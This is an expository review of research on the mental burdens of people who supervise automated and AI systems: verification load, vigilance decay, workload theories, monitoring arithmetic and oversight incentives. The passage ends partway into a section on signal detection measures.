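# Verification load and vigilance decay in people who supervise automated systems

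## What supervisors of automated systems do, and the two burdens they carry

People who work with automation spend much of their time supervising it. They watch a machine or a program, check what it produces, approve or reject the result, and step in when something goes wrong. Pilots and power station operators have done this for decades. Artificial intelligence has brought the same role into offices, hospitals and schools, where policy documents call the supervisor the "human in the loop". Supervisors can wear out from having too much to check, and can also stop paying attention because too little happens.

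A hypothetical compliance officer at a bank might face both burdens in one day. From nine until one, the officer reviews forty reports that an AI model wrote overnight about customers whose accounts looked suspicious. Each report cites transactions, ends in a recommendation and reads well, even when it is wrong. To check a report, the officer has to open the account, match amounts and dates, and work out whether the recommendation follows. This is verification load, the mental work of judging output that one did not produce, often without seeing how it was produced. It grows with the number of reports rather than the number of errors, because the officer has to check every report to find the faulty ones.

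From two until six the officer supervises a different system, which screens payments as customers make them. It clears nearly all of them and holds a few, and the officer can reverse any of its decisions. It has made one serious mistake since the spring. On most afternoons nothing on the screen needs a response. By four o'clock the officer is looking at the display but thinking about something else, and after some months the officer no longer expects to find anything wrong. This is vigilance decay, the loss of attention, over minutes or months, in a supervisor who has little to do.

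### From operating to supervising

Much of the vocabulary for such jobs comes from undersea work. In the 1970s engineers wanted machines with cameras and mechanical arms to replace divers, who were dying in alarming numbers in the North Sea, but no computer of the time could run such a machine unaided. The compromise was supervisory control, in which the machine runs itself for short periods under restricted conditions while a person monitors it, reprograms it and occasionally takes the controls. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, T. L. Brooks built a manipulator that worked this way. The operator taught the arm to take a nut off a bolt and put it in a box, saved the sequence, and could then run it with one button and stop it with another.

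Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, distinguished ten levels at which a person and a computer can divide such work. At level one the person does everything until handing the computer an instruction to carry out. The computer lists options at level two, recommends one at level three and selects one at level four, but the person still decides whether to act on it. At level five the computer acts once the person approves, and at level six it acts unless the person stops it in time. From level seven upwards the computer does the whole job. It reports to the person every time at level seven, on request at level eight, and only when its own rules call for a report at level nine. At level ten its rules also determine whether it does the job at all.

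The compliance officer works at level five in the morning, since no report leaves the office without a signature, and at about level seven in the afternoon. A small move up the scale can exchange one burden for the other. At level five the supervisor must answer every item, while one level higher no response counts as approval. The scale doesn't measure how many items arrive in an hour or how often the computer errs, and a supervisor's day depends heavily on both. In *Automation*, Sheridan later divided the job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience, and listed "erratic mental workload" among the things that alienate people from automated work.

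In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why the job left to the operator is awkward. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor everything else and take over in an emergency. Taking over requires a feel for the current state of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get this feel, but a supervisor who has to respond quickly to a fault does not have that time.

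Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments and concluded that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. That conclusion goes further than the experiments do, because Mackworth's observers went on detecting signals, though fewer of them. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

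Companies install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account. The person checking it therefore cannot follow its calculations as they happen and can only ask whether the result looks acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the checker has little basis for judging the result. Bainbridge called the resulting job "very boring but very responsible", and knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to keep the operators from switching the process to manual.

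Most of this concerns monitoring when little is happening. But Bainbridge also mentioned an early case of verification load, decades before language models. In a study by A. R. Ephrath, computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

According to *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), generative AI has shifted people from supervising automated processes to evaluating AI-made work, which they may keep approving while paying only superficial attention to the details that need their judgement. There is often no single correct answer to compare long prose or code with. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses AI agents, programs that carry out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Users have to oversee an agent while getting a job done with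 it, and its plans, actions and intermediate results arrive faster than anyone can review them. Many users end up clicking through repeated permission requests, a habit called "approval fatigue".

### Hallsworth's three claims

In the 2026 essay *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth predicts that supervisors of AI will face two burdens, "verification burdens" from too much stimulus and "vigilance atrophy" from too little. Hallsworth claims that both can affect the same person on the same day and that they call for almost opposite responses. The essay's evidence is thin: a survey of workers who reported "AI brain fry", some older findings on automation, and conversations with software engineers. Fatigue researchers had already drawn a similar distinction between active fatigue, which follows prolonged high demand, and passive fatigue, which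 follows prolonged monitoring.

The second claim has a milder and a stronger form. In the milder form, a person is overloaded at ten and idle at three, like the compliance officer. In the stronger form, which Hallsworth imagines later in the essay, a supervisor is too exhausted to catch errors and therefore stops caring whether any get through, so the first burden causes the second instead of alternating with it.

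Hallsworth's suggestions for overload and fading attention are less opposed than the claim of opposite responses suggests. Against overload, the essay proposes limits on how many AI systems one person supervises, interfaces that structure the checking, and hours free of AI oversight. Against fading attention, it proposes deliberate practice of the tasks the AI has taken over, stronger professional networks, and restoring meaning to the job. An hour spent doing the work by hand, away from AI output, would serve both purposes. The conflict is sharper over the amount of checking, because an overloaded supervisor needs less of it and an idle one may need more.

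The most original part of the essay explains why fluent AI might worsen both burdens. Older instruments misled people too, so Hallsworth dropped an initial contrast between older machines that announce their failures and AI that does not. During the Three Mile Island accident, an indicator showed a valve as closed when it had stuck open. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that alarms reporting an American missile attack were false. Good supervisors look twice because they know instruments can be wrong. But a language model, unlike a gauge, explains its output, hedges, and produces what looks like careful self-examination when someone asks whether it is sure. Hallsworth compares the effect to a homunculus, a little supervisor inside the machine who will speak up if anything is wrong. People who trust this apparent self-monitoring relax, while those who have seen it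 fail have to check everything, including the explanations, and tire themselves out.

Measurements support the premise that models monitor themselves less well than they appear to. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models' stated confidence averaged 88 percent, but only 79 percent of their answers were right. A supervisor who took the stated figure at face value would expect 12 wrong answers in a hundred and get 21. Confidence also varied less than accuracy as questions became harder, which makes it a poor guide to which answers are wrong. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models gave higher confidence to their own answers than to a user's, and that their confidence matched their accuracy less well for their own.

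*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) provides the most striking result but also the weakest, since it tested six models on only one narrow task, judging the age of a text's author, and one of them, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. For five of the models, confidence on an item was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. The model that gave the most extensive diagnosis of its own mistakes was the least accurate and the most confident. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) documents the over-reliance described in its title. The link from over-reliance on an answer to exhaustion or fading attention over a working day is Hallsworth's conjecture.

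### Workload, vigilance, complacency and bias

Mental workload is the demand a task makes relative to a person's capacity, so the same forty reports can be a light morning for a veteran and a crushing one for a novice. Researchers often measure it by asking. The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. In the full version they also go through all fifteen possible pairs of scales and pick from each pair the one that contributed more to their workload. The number of picks, from 0 to 5, becomes that scale's weight, and the overall score is the weighted average:

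workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

where each r is a rating from 0 to 100 and each w a weight. If the officer rates mental demand at 80 and picks it in all five of its pairs, it adds about 27 points to the score. Some researchers skip the weighting to save time, though *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) found that the full version gives more insight at a reasonable cost to participants. The score remains a person's own impression. And because frustration counts towards it, someone whom hours of watching have bored and irritated can report a considerable workload, so the total alone does not reveal which burden a supervisor carries.

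Vigilance is the ability to sustain attention for a long time while waiting for rare, unpredictable signals. The vigilance decrement is the measured decline, within one session, in detection of such signals or in speed of response to them. Vigilance decay is a broader term that also includes the officer's gradual loss, over months, of the expectation that a signal will come, which a two-hour test cannot measure.

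Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, as when an officer stops looking at the payments screen. A supervisor who rarely checks a system may be behaving sensibly if it almost never fails and a failure would do little harm. Automation bias means accepting a system's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself, as when an officer signs a report because the model recommended it. This bias leads to errors of omission, when a person misses a problem that the system did not flag, and errors of commission, when a person follows wrong advice.

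A review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), traced complacency and automation bias to the way people allocate attention, and found both in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. In the experiments, complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. On that evidence, supervisors neglect the machine when they are busy, which is hard to reconcile with Hallsworth's scheme, where complacency comes from too little stimulus. An older observation by H. W. Sinaiko, which Bainbridge quoted, points the other way: operators with light loads let the computer take most of the responsibility for assigning tasks, while those with heavy loads overrode it much more often. The first finding concerns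 how closely people watch a system and the second whether they let it decide, but together they make it unsafe to infer a supervisor's attention from workload alone.

Loss of attention also differs from loss of skill, and vigilance decay refers only to the first. An inattentive officer could recognise a fraudulent payment but is not looking, whereas one who has lost the skill examines the payment and sees nothing wrong. Rest may restore attention, but skill returns only with practice. Bainbridge warned that an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one, and that the next generation may never acquire the skill. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training. Hallsworth's "vigilance atrophy" covers both losses, while Mitchell and colleagues treat them separately.

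### What each kind of evidence can show

Laboratory experiments isolate causes best because the researcher sets how often faults appear and how long people watch. But the volunteers have little at stake, and sessions last only an hour or two. Simulator and road studies are more realistic and can vary the demand from too little to too much, but they are also short, and drivers or pilots who know they are in a trial may expect something to go wrong. Researchers can also put known errors into AI output and count exactly how many the people checking it miss. How far that count applies to a real job depends on how common and how obvious the errors are there.

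Surveys and interviews cover people who do this work for a living, over months, and are the main source on how it feels. They cannot easily establish that AI caused the exhaustion people report, and they are even less reliable on inattention, because people who miss a fault usually do not know it. Usage records avoid that problem by showing what supervisors did, such as how long they took before pressing "approve", but a two-second approval may reflect either carelessness or well-founded trust. Accident investigations can reconstruct a single failure in great detail, but they start from cases that ended badly and provide little evidence of how often the same lapse did no harm.

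All of these can support Hallsworth's first claim. The second is harder to test because researchers have to follow the same people from a busy morning into a quiet afternoon, so a one-time questionnaire is not enough. To test the third, a trial would have to measure how a remedy for one burden affects the other. For example, it could measure whether cutting the officer's reports from forty to twenty leaves the officer more alert at four o'clock or merely idle from eleven.

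## Theories of how too much and too little demand impair attention

Halving the compliance officer's morning reports would sharpen the officer's attention at four o'clock only if the reports use up something the officer needs in the afternoon. It would make little difference if the officer drifts off because the payments screen is dull. Psychologists have theories for both explanations, and the theories disagree about whether watching a quiet screen is easy.

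### The inverted U

The most familiar theory, which textbooks call the Yerkes-Dodson law, is that performance follows an inverted U as arousal increases. Arousal is the general level of nervous activity, from sleep to high alert. Performance peaks at a moderate level of arousal and falls on either side. According to this theory, the compliance officer's arousal is too high in the morning and too low in the afternoon, and supervision is best somewhere in between.

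*Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance*, a review for NASA (Staal, 2004), traces the Yerkes-Dodson law to an experiment on mice. Robert Yerkes and John Dodson used electric shocks to teach mice to choose a white doorway over a black one, and counted how many attempts the mice needed at different strengths of shock. They published the results in 1908 but had not measured how aroused the mice were. Psychologists largely ignored the work until 1957, when P. L. Broadhurst revived it with an experiment in which rats swam faster under water the longer they had been submerged, up to a point. Later authors replaced arousal on the horizontal axis with stress, motivation or anxiety, although these are different things.

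Scholars still dispute the original finding. *Cognitive, Endocrine and Mechanistic Perspectives on Non-Linear Relationships* lists replications in cats, rats and people, and points out that Yerkes and Dodson found the curve only on difficult tasks. On an easy task, the mice did better as the shocks grew stronger. Staal cites reviews that found repeated failures to replicate the result in other animals. *From law to folklore*, which traces how the experiment became a rule for managing stress at work, found insufficient evidence for that use. Even a perfect replication would concern animals learning to avoid pain, which is a very different task from reading forty reports.

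Arousal alone is also a poor explanation for impaired attention. In 1963, Donald Broadbent compared how several sources of stress affected performance on the same task. Lost sleep made people slower but no less accurate, while noise and heat made them less accurate but no slower. Heat impaired performance at the start of the task, and noise and lost sleep impaired it towards the end. If all three worked by moving people along a single scale of arousal, they should have had similar effects.

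Hancock and Ganey (2003), in *From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U*, rejected the law on both grounds. They called it "over-simplistic and fundamentally flawed" and proposed replacing it with a curve that has a long flat top, which Peter Hancock and Joel Warm had drawn in 1989.

### Hancock and Warm's model

Hancock first studied how heat and cold affect vigilance. In *Sustained attention under thermal stress* (1986), he sorted vigilance experiments by how the observers' deep body temperature changed, and concluded that heat impairs performance when that temperature is changing, rather than whenever the room is hot. Performance therefore depended mainly on whether the person could still adapt. *A Dynamic Model of Stress and Sustained Attention* (Hancock and Warm, 1989) extended this idea from body temperature to attention.

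In Hancock and Warm's model, the task itself is the main source of stress, and surroundings such as noise and heat add to it. People respond to the total demand partly in ways all humans share, such as releasing stress hormones, and partly in individual ways, such as the coping strategy they pick. Over a wide middle range of demand, these responses keep performance level. Adaptation breaks down when demand is too high (hyperstress) or too low (hypostress).

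Szalma and Teo (2012), in *Spatial and temporal task characteristics as stress*, describe the model as a set of nested zones. In the innermost zone, changes in demand require no adjustment. Further out, the person has to put in more effort but does not mind. Beyond this comfort zone, the work starts to feel stressful, though its quality holds up. Past the next threshold performance falls, and past the outermost one the body's own regulation fails and the person may lose consciousness. The same sequence occurs whether demand becomes too high or too low.

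Suppose the officer is comfortable with forty reports in a morning, feels harried at fifty but still catches the faulty ones, and begins to miss them at seventy. If the performance curve has a flat top, going from forty reports to thirty might change nothing that an employer could measure, whereas on an inverted U, which has only one best point, any change in load would alter performance. This sequence also suggests that complaints about workload come before errors and can serve as a warning.

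Hancock and Warm divided the demand of a task into two parts. Information rate covers timing, such as how many items arrive per minute. Information structure covers how the task is laid out and what it means to the person, including how many displays the person must watch. An employer could therefore overload an officer who reviews reports by sending them faster or by making each one harder to piece together, and each change might worsen the effect of the other. The model also allows for a small increase in demand at the edge of a zone to cause a sudden collapse.

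Szalma and Teo tested these ideas on 318 students, who watched two-digit numbers on a screen and pressed a key whenever the two digits were equal or differed by one. Each student worked through four twelve-minute periods, watching one, two, four or eight displays. Depending on the student's group, the numbers changed 8, 12, 16 or 20 times a minute. In the easiest condition, students caught 95 percent of the signals and rated their workload at 23 out of 100 on the NASA-TLX. In the hardest, they caught 28 percent and rated their workload at 56.

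The two kinds of demand did compound each other. With a single display, detections fell from 95 to 88 percent as the pace rose. With eight displays, they fell from 55 percent at the slowest pace to 49 percent at 16 numbers a minute, then to 28 percent at 20. The model allows for such a sudden drop, but it appeared only with eight displays at the fastest pace. Reported workload rose gradually throughout.

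Workload ratings were a poor warning of missed signals. With eight displays, the group shown numbers at the fastest rate caught about half as many signals as the group shown them at the slowest rate, but rated its workload less than four points higher. With four displays, the group shown 8 numbers a minute detected 87 percent of signals and the group shown 12 detected 75 percent, but the second group rated its workload only about two points higher. These comparisons were between different groups of students in short sessions, but the result is a concern for any employer who relies on supervisors to report when they have too much to do.

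The experiment is much less informative about too little demand. The students saw ten signals every three minutes, or 200 an hour, so even the slowest condition was busy compared with the payments screen. Their self-reports show slight signs of boredom. Worry, a scale that includes thoughts unrelated to the task, was higher with one display than with eight, and students who watched one display at the slowest pace reported the lowest engagement of any group. But those students missed hardly any signals. Szalma and Teo noted that direct evidence for hypostress was still lacking for complex mental tasks, so the low-demand half of Hancock and Warm's curve had weaker support than the high-demand half.

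### Active fatigue, passive fatigue and Hockey's account of strain

Desmond and Hancock took a similar two-sided view in 2001 when they distinguished active from passive fatigue. Their typical case of active fatigue was a driver who keeps steering and braking in traffic, while passive fatigue builds up over hours in which a person seems to be doing nothing. They expected automation to replace drivers' active fatigue with passive fatigue, and Dyani Saxby later tested this prediction in a driving simulator.

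The distinction fits office work less well. Desmond and Hancock defined active fatigue by perceptual and motor adjustments, and someone who reads a report for six minutes and then clicks "approve" makes hardly any. Later writers broadened the term. In *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, Chong and Baldwin (2021) describe active fatigue as dependent on mental load and time on the task, and passive fatigue as dependent on low arousal. By that definition, the officer's morning qualifies as active. Their review adds fatigue from lost sleep and the time of day, which complicates any comparison of a busy morning with a quiet afternoon. An officer who drifts off at four might be bored, worn out by the reports, or at a low point in the daily cycle.

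Chong and Baldwin also use arousal to explain passive fatigue, but in more physiological terms. The locus coeruleus, a small nucleus in the brainstem, supplies nearly all the norepinephrine in the cerebral cortex. Relevant signals stand out when its baseline activity is moderate, but irrelevant ones compete with them when that activity is too high or too low, so the relation resembles the Yerkes-Dodson curve. It is not yet clear whether a bored supervisor's baseline activity is too high or too low. They link low arousal to small pupils, a sign of low baseline activity, but elsewhere in their review they link it to high baseline activity and a search for something more rewarding to do.

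The British psychologist Robert Hockey used a theory of control to explain what people decide to do when a job becomes too hard, a question that neither Hancock's models nor the physiology answers. *Hybrid framework of fatigue* (Borghetti, Curley and colleagues, 2024) describes his theory as a system with two loops. In the lower loop, a person performs well-practised work without noticeable effort. An internal monitor compares the results with the person's goals and passes control to the upper loop when the results fall short. The person can then try harder, which protects the work but causes strain, or lower the goal, which relieves the strain but lets the work deteriorate.

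Hockey distinguished three resulting states. An engaged person makes an effort without distress, a strained person makes an effort with distress, and a disengaged person feels no distress because they have stopped making an effort. Szalma and Teo matched these states to Hancock and Warm's zones. Once performance starts to fall, some people keep straining and report rising workload, while others give up and report falling workload. A low workload rating can therefore come from an officer who finds the job easy or from one who has stopped trying.

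This provides a decades-old mechanism for Hallsworth's stronger claim, that exhaustion makes supervisors stop caring about errors. An officer who cannot check forty reports properly by one o'clock can stay late or decide that reading the summary counts as checking. The second choice feels better immediately and leaves no trace unless someone discovers a faulty report. Unlike Hancock and Warm, Hockey expected performance to decline gradually under load. Szalma and Teo's workload ratings fit Hockey's view better, but their steepest drop in accuracy does not.

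Strain can also cause impairments outside the main task, which Hockey called "latent decrements". According to *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel*, people under strain may neglect peripheral tasks and fall back on mental shortcuts while their main task looks unaffected. For instance, an officer might still catch wrong amounts but no longer notice that three reports concern the same customer.

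Reviewers disagree about whether effort can run out in Hockey's theory. *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* presents it as a limited resource that prolonged stress depletes. Borghetti and colleagues interpret fatigue in the theory as a matter of regulation rather than depletion. *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making* leaves the question of total resources open and emphasises that fatigue shifts a person's priorities. If effort runs out, the officer needs rest, but if priorities shift, a good enough reason to continue might be sufficient.

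### Rival explanations of the vigilance decrement

The same disagreement appears in research on monitoring. According to resource depletion theory, monitoring is hard work. Telling a rare signal from many near-identical events takes continuous concentration, and detection falls because the watcher's attentional resources run down with no chance to recover. The opposing view is that monitoring is too dull to hold attention. In the mindlessness version, associated with Ian Robertson, monotony leads people to withdraw attention and carry on by rote. In the mind-wandering version, their attention moves to unrelated thoughts.

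Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, list questions that the two camps should answer differently. The table below follows their list but changes one prediction and adds a column for cost-benefit accounts. In their list, mindlessness theory predicts an equal or steeper decline on harder tasks. This is difficult to reconcile with the theory, and Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, count better performance on more demanding tasks as evidence for it.

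| Question | Resource depletion | Mindlessness and mind-wandering | Cost-benefit accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does monitoring take effort? | Yes, and the effort causes the decline | Little, except to come back after a lapse | Yes, and people weigh it against what they gain |
| What happens if the task gets harder? | Steeper decline | Shallower decline, if the difficulty holds attention | Depends on whether interest or cost rises more |
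| What happens if it gets more engaging? | The same or a steeper decline | Shallower decline | Shallower decline |
| Do stray thoughts increase with time? | No, they decrease, because they need resources too | Yes | Yes, as the task loses value compared with other uses of the mind |

Depletion theory has long had the advantage of explaining why people find monitoring tiring. According to Guidetti and colleagues, early boredom theories could not account for the effort and stress that people report after a period of monitoring. Depletion theory's weakness is that it has trouble identifying the resource that runs out. One candidate is energy. Brain cells called astrocytes store a reserve of sugar for neurons that are working hard, and Guidetti and colleagues describe studies in which blood flow to the brain slowed as vigilance declined. Chong and Baldwin object that the brain's total energy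 use barely changes between rest and hard thought, and that local blood flow changes by 5 percent at most.

Chong and Baldwin suggest that attention declines because a load builds up, not because a store of energy runs out. Connections between neurons strengthen during waking activity, and sleep brings them back into balance, so a long watch might add to this load. The officer's lunch hour might refill a store of energy, but it could do little about a load that only sleep removes.

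Cost-benefit accounts do not assume that mental resources run down. In the opportunity-cost model, capacity stays constant, and people continually weigh the value of staying on the task against whatever else they could do or think about, usually without being aware of it. The longer they watch without seeing a signal, the more often they turn to something else. The model does not treat this as a malfunction. An officer who has seen two thousand correct payments in a row has good reason to think faults are rare, and planning dinner may be a reasonable use of the next minute, but the officer bears little of the harm if a fault is missed.

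The resource-control theory of David Thomson and colleagues combines parts of the other theories. It holds that capacity stays constant and the mind wanders by default, so a person needs active control to stay on the task, and this control weakens with time. Stray thoughts do no harm as long as the task leaves capacity to spare. The officer could therefore daydream through the afternoon, still catch an obvious fault and miss a subtle one. Hemmerich and colleagues find the theory vague about why control weakens.

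Borghetti and colleagues fill part of this gap by combining Hockey's theory with a computer model in which attention drops out for tens of milliseconds at a time. These microlapses become more frequent as the task goes on. Bella Veksler and a colleague had already fitted the model to a simple reaction test, where it reproduced a rise in slow responses from 1 percent early on to over 5 percent by the end. Borghetti and colleagues adjusted the model using a measure of fast brain waves as a stand-in for motivation, and this version fitted their data at least as well as the older one. However, the brain-wave measure did not correlate with how much people slowed down, so the link to motivation remains tentative.

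According to Hemmerich and colleagues, Hancock has since argued, more radically, that researchers create the decrement by forcing people to watch, and that it results more from laboratory design than from any limit of the mind. Hemmerich and colleagues disagree, because studies of automated driving and military monitoring have found similar declines. Even if it is right about laboratories, Hancock's explanation would not help the officer, because an employer who assigns someone to a payments screen for four hours also forces that person to watch.

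Researchers have not settled on one theory of the vigilance decrement. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory accounts for it, though the newer studies they introduce give more weight to motivation than to depletion. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a compromise in which overload produces active fatigue, underload produces passive fatigue, and attention lasts longest when demand is moderate. One experiment found that pattern, but the result does not always replicate. *Bridging Exercise Science, Cognitive Psychology, and Medical Practice* calls the dispute mainly semantic because nobody can yet measure the competing causes directly.

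The theories imply different treatments for the officer at four o'clock. Some extra work would help if the payments screen is too dull, but if watching it is exhausting, extra work would make matters worse and the officer needs a shorter watch. If the exhaustion theory is right, "underload" would be partly a misnomer, since a job that requires few responses can still demand a lot of concentration. Both of Hallsworth's burdens would then be forms of overload, and rest would be a remedy for both. Cost-benefit accounts suggest a third treatment, making it more worthwhile to look.

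### High volume and rare faults in the same hour

So far the officer has been overloaded in the morning and underloaded in the afternoon. Supervisors of AI agents can meet both conditions at once, as some arithmetic shows. Engineers who study how many robots one person can control use a measure called fan-out, the number of machines a person can serve without making any of them wait:

fan-out = (time an agent works alone + checking time) / checking time

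Suppose an agent works alone for 24 minutes and its supervisor then needs 6 minutes to check the result. The cycle lasts 30 minutes, so fan-out is 30 / 6 = 5. Each agent takes up 20 percent of the supervisor's time, a share known as utilisation, and five agents take up all of it.

If the employer assigns eight agents, checking their work properly would take 160 percent of the supervisor's time, so either the checks get shorter or the agents wait. If each agent still delivers every half hour, the supervisor receives 16 results an hour and has 3.75 minutes for each instead of 6. A supervisor who insists on 6 minutes can check only ten an hour, and each agent then stands idle for 18 minutes in every 48-minute cycle. An employer who bought eight agents to save time will see the idle agents on a chart but not the shortened checks.

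Suppose that one result in 200 is faulty. At 16 results an hour, a fault occurs every 12.5 hours on average, or about once in a day and a half of work. The supervisor is far too busy yet almost never finds a fault. By comparison, Szalma and Teo's students encountered a signal every 18 seconds.

The job is quiet when an agent works alone for 114 minutes at a time. Each cycle lasts two hours, and the agent takes up 5 percent of the supervisor's time. At the same error rate, it produces a fault once in 400 hours, or about ten working weeks. This job is much slower than the busy one, but in both, 199 of every 200 results are fine. The pace of the work and the rarity of faults are separate quantities, though people tend to conflate them when they use the words "overload" and "underload".

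The theories differ on which of these supervisors will struggle more to stay attentive. Depletion theory suggests the busy one, who makes more judgements per hour and has no time to recover. On a pure boredom account, the quiet one's attention should drift sooner, although 199 acceptable reports in a row could become monotonous at any speed. On a cost-benefit account, each check has the same 0.5 percent chance of finding a problem for both supervisors, but the busy one has a stronger reason to skip it because other reports are always waiting.

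This simplified example assumes that all tasks take the same time, that faults are evenly spread, and that a six-minute check would find them. It leaves out the time a supervisor needs to switch between agents' work. The figure of 3.75 minutes also assumes that agents keep to their half-hour schedule. If each agent starts again as soon as the supervisor has finished with it, shorter checks bring the next result sooner, and the time per check falls to about 3.4 minutes.

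Real tasks vary in length, so several agents may finish together even when the average load is manageable. This is one reason to keep utilisation well below 100 percent. A rule of thumb from research on drone operators is that performance falls above about 70 percent utilisation. In the example, that limit would allow three agents, at 60 percent, rather than five.

Queueing theory supports a margin but gives no special status to 70 percent. If results arrive at random and the time to check them varies at random too, the average wait before a check begins is:

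wait = checking time × u / (1 − u)

where u is utilisation. With checks that average 6 minutes, the wait is 6 minutes at 50 percent, 14 minutes at 70 percent and 54 minutes at 90 percent. The formula exaggerates the wait when there are only a few agents, because an agent in the queue is not producing anything new. But the curve has no kink at 70 percent or anywhere else. Any sharp drop in performance would have to come from the person, and where that happens probably depends on the task. Szalma and Teo's students had a sharp drop with eight displays and none with one. Utilisation counts minutes and ignores how hard those minutes are, so a limit that suits drone operators may be too generous for someone checking legal reasoning, or too strict for someone checking addresses.

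### Paying people to look for rare faults

Cost-benefit accounts concern what a person gains from paying attention, which an employer can change with money. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this becomes more expensive as AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as errors become rarer, because employers can seldom observe effort directly. They see whether the final result was right, and with a reliable AI it usually is, whether or not anyone checked.

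A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose that a careful check costs the supervisor effort worth $1 and always finds the fault if there is one. The employer pays a bonus for each result that turns out to be correct. With one fault in 200, a supervisor who approves everything unread still collects 199 bonuses out of 200. Checking all 200 costs $200 in effort and earns one more bonus, so it pays only if the bonus is at least $200 per result. In general:

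bonus ≥ c / p

where c is the cost of a check to the supervisor and p is the share of results that contain a fault. With a worse AI that errs once in 20, a bonus of $20 is enough.

Suppose also that a missed fault costs the employer $10,000. Leaving the better AI unchecked loses an average of $50 per result, and having it checked costs $200, so the employer will skip the check. The worse AI costs $20 per result with a supervisor who catches every fault, so the employer is better off using it, even though checking the better AI takes only $1 of effort and prevents an average loss of $50. Bastani and Cachon conclude that companies may rationally delay adopting better AI, choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, or give up on human checking and accept occasional failures.

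The result depends on how the employer pays supervisors. A reward of $200 for each fault found would cost only $1 per result on average. But the supervisor's income would depend on luck and rise when the AI got worse, and somebody would have to confirm that each reported fault was real. A $200 fine for each missed fault would also be cheap for the employer, but a supervisor paid $1 a check for 16 checks an hour would lose more than a day's pay for a single miss. The paradox is strongest where pay depends on the accuracy of the final result and supervisors cannot bear large penalties.

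It also assumes that people check only when it pays them to. Many compliance officers presumably read reports because it is their job, and in Hockey's theory the satisfaction of reaching a goal also matters. According to Knowledge at Wharton's article, professional norms alone will not sustain attention when an AI rarely fails, but the economic argument cannot establish this claim about behaviour. One of the article's recommendations does not rely on pay. If an AI is predictably strong on some tasks and weak on others, supervisors can concentrate on the weak ones, where p is higher and a check is more likely to find something.

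The formula treats c, the cost of a check, as fixed, but a check that costs $1 of effort at nine in the morning may cost $2 after thirty reports. The bonus needed at one fault in 200 would then be $400. The supervisor of eight agents faces both fatigue and rare faults, and their effects multiply because the cost of a check is divided by the chance of finding a fault.

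## Laboratory experiments on long monitoring

During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for blips from German submarines. According to Joel Warm's *Vigilance and Target Detection* (1993), these observers were extensively trained and highly motivated, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why, and he studied the problem in the laboratory.

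### The clock test

Mackworth's task reproduced the monotony of watching a radar screen and little else. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a blank white face in equal steps, one per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it jumped two steps at once, and the observer had to report it. At that rate, a two-hour watch contained 72 signals among some 7,200 movements, or about one in a hundred.

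Detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. The same early drop appeared in many later experiments with other tasks. In a 1974 review, Teichner concluded that the whole decline occurred within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, reproduce three early detection curves from different laboratories, all with about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from roughly 85 to 75 percent in one laboratory and from around 70 to just over 50 percent in the other two, then levelled off. The final level differed more between laboratories than detection fell within a watch.

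Mackworth also tried to change how performance declined over time. A half-hour break restored it completely. Waiting for a telephone call while watching the clock made some observers worse overall, but their performance rose sharply when the call came after an hour, with a message encouraging them to try harder. Warning observers of a "danger zone" when they should expect more signals had no effect. The improvement after the call is hard to reconcile with the theory that watching drains a resource, because these observers had not rested, though they may have had some capacity in reserve.

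### Noticing a fault and reporting it

A detection rate could fall because observers have become worse at telling a double jump from a single one, or because they have become less willing to report a double jump they only half-notice. In the early 1960s, psychologists began applying signal detection theory to vigilance, which let them separate these explanations by using counts of false alarms as well as detections.

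Suppose each payment on the compliance officer's afternoon screen arouses some degree of suspicion. Frauds arouse more on average, but some honest payments look odd and some frauds look ordinary. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for frauds and for honest payments, in standard deviations. The response criterion is the level of suspicion at which the officer reports a payment. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate H, the share of frauds reported, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of honest payments reported:

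d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

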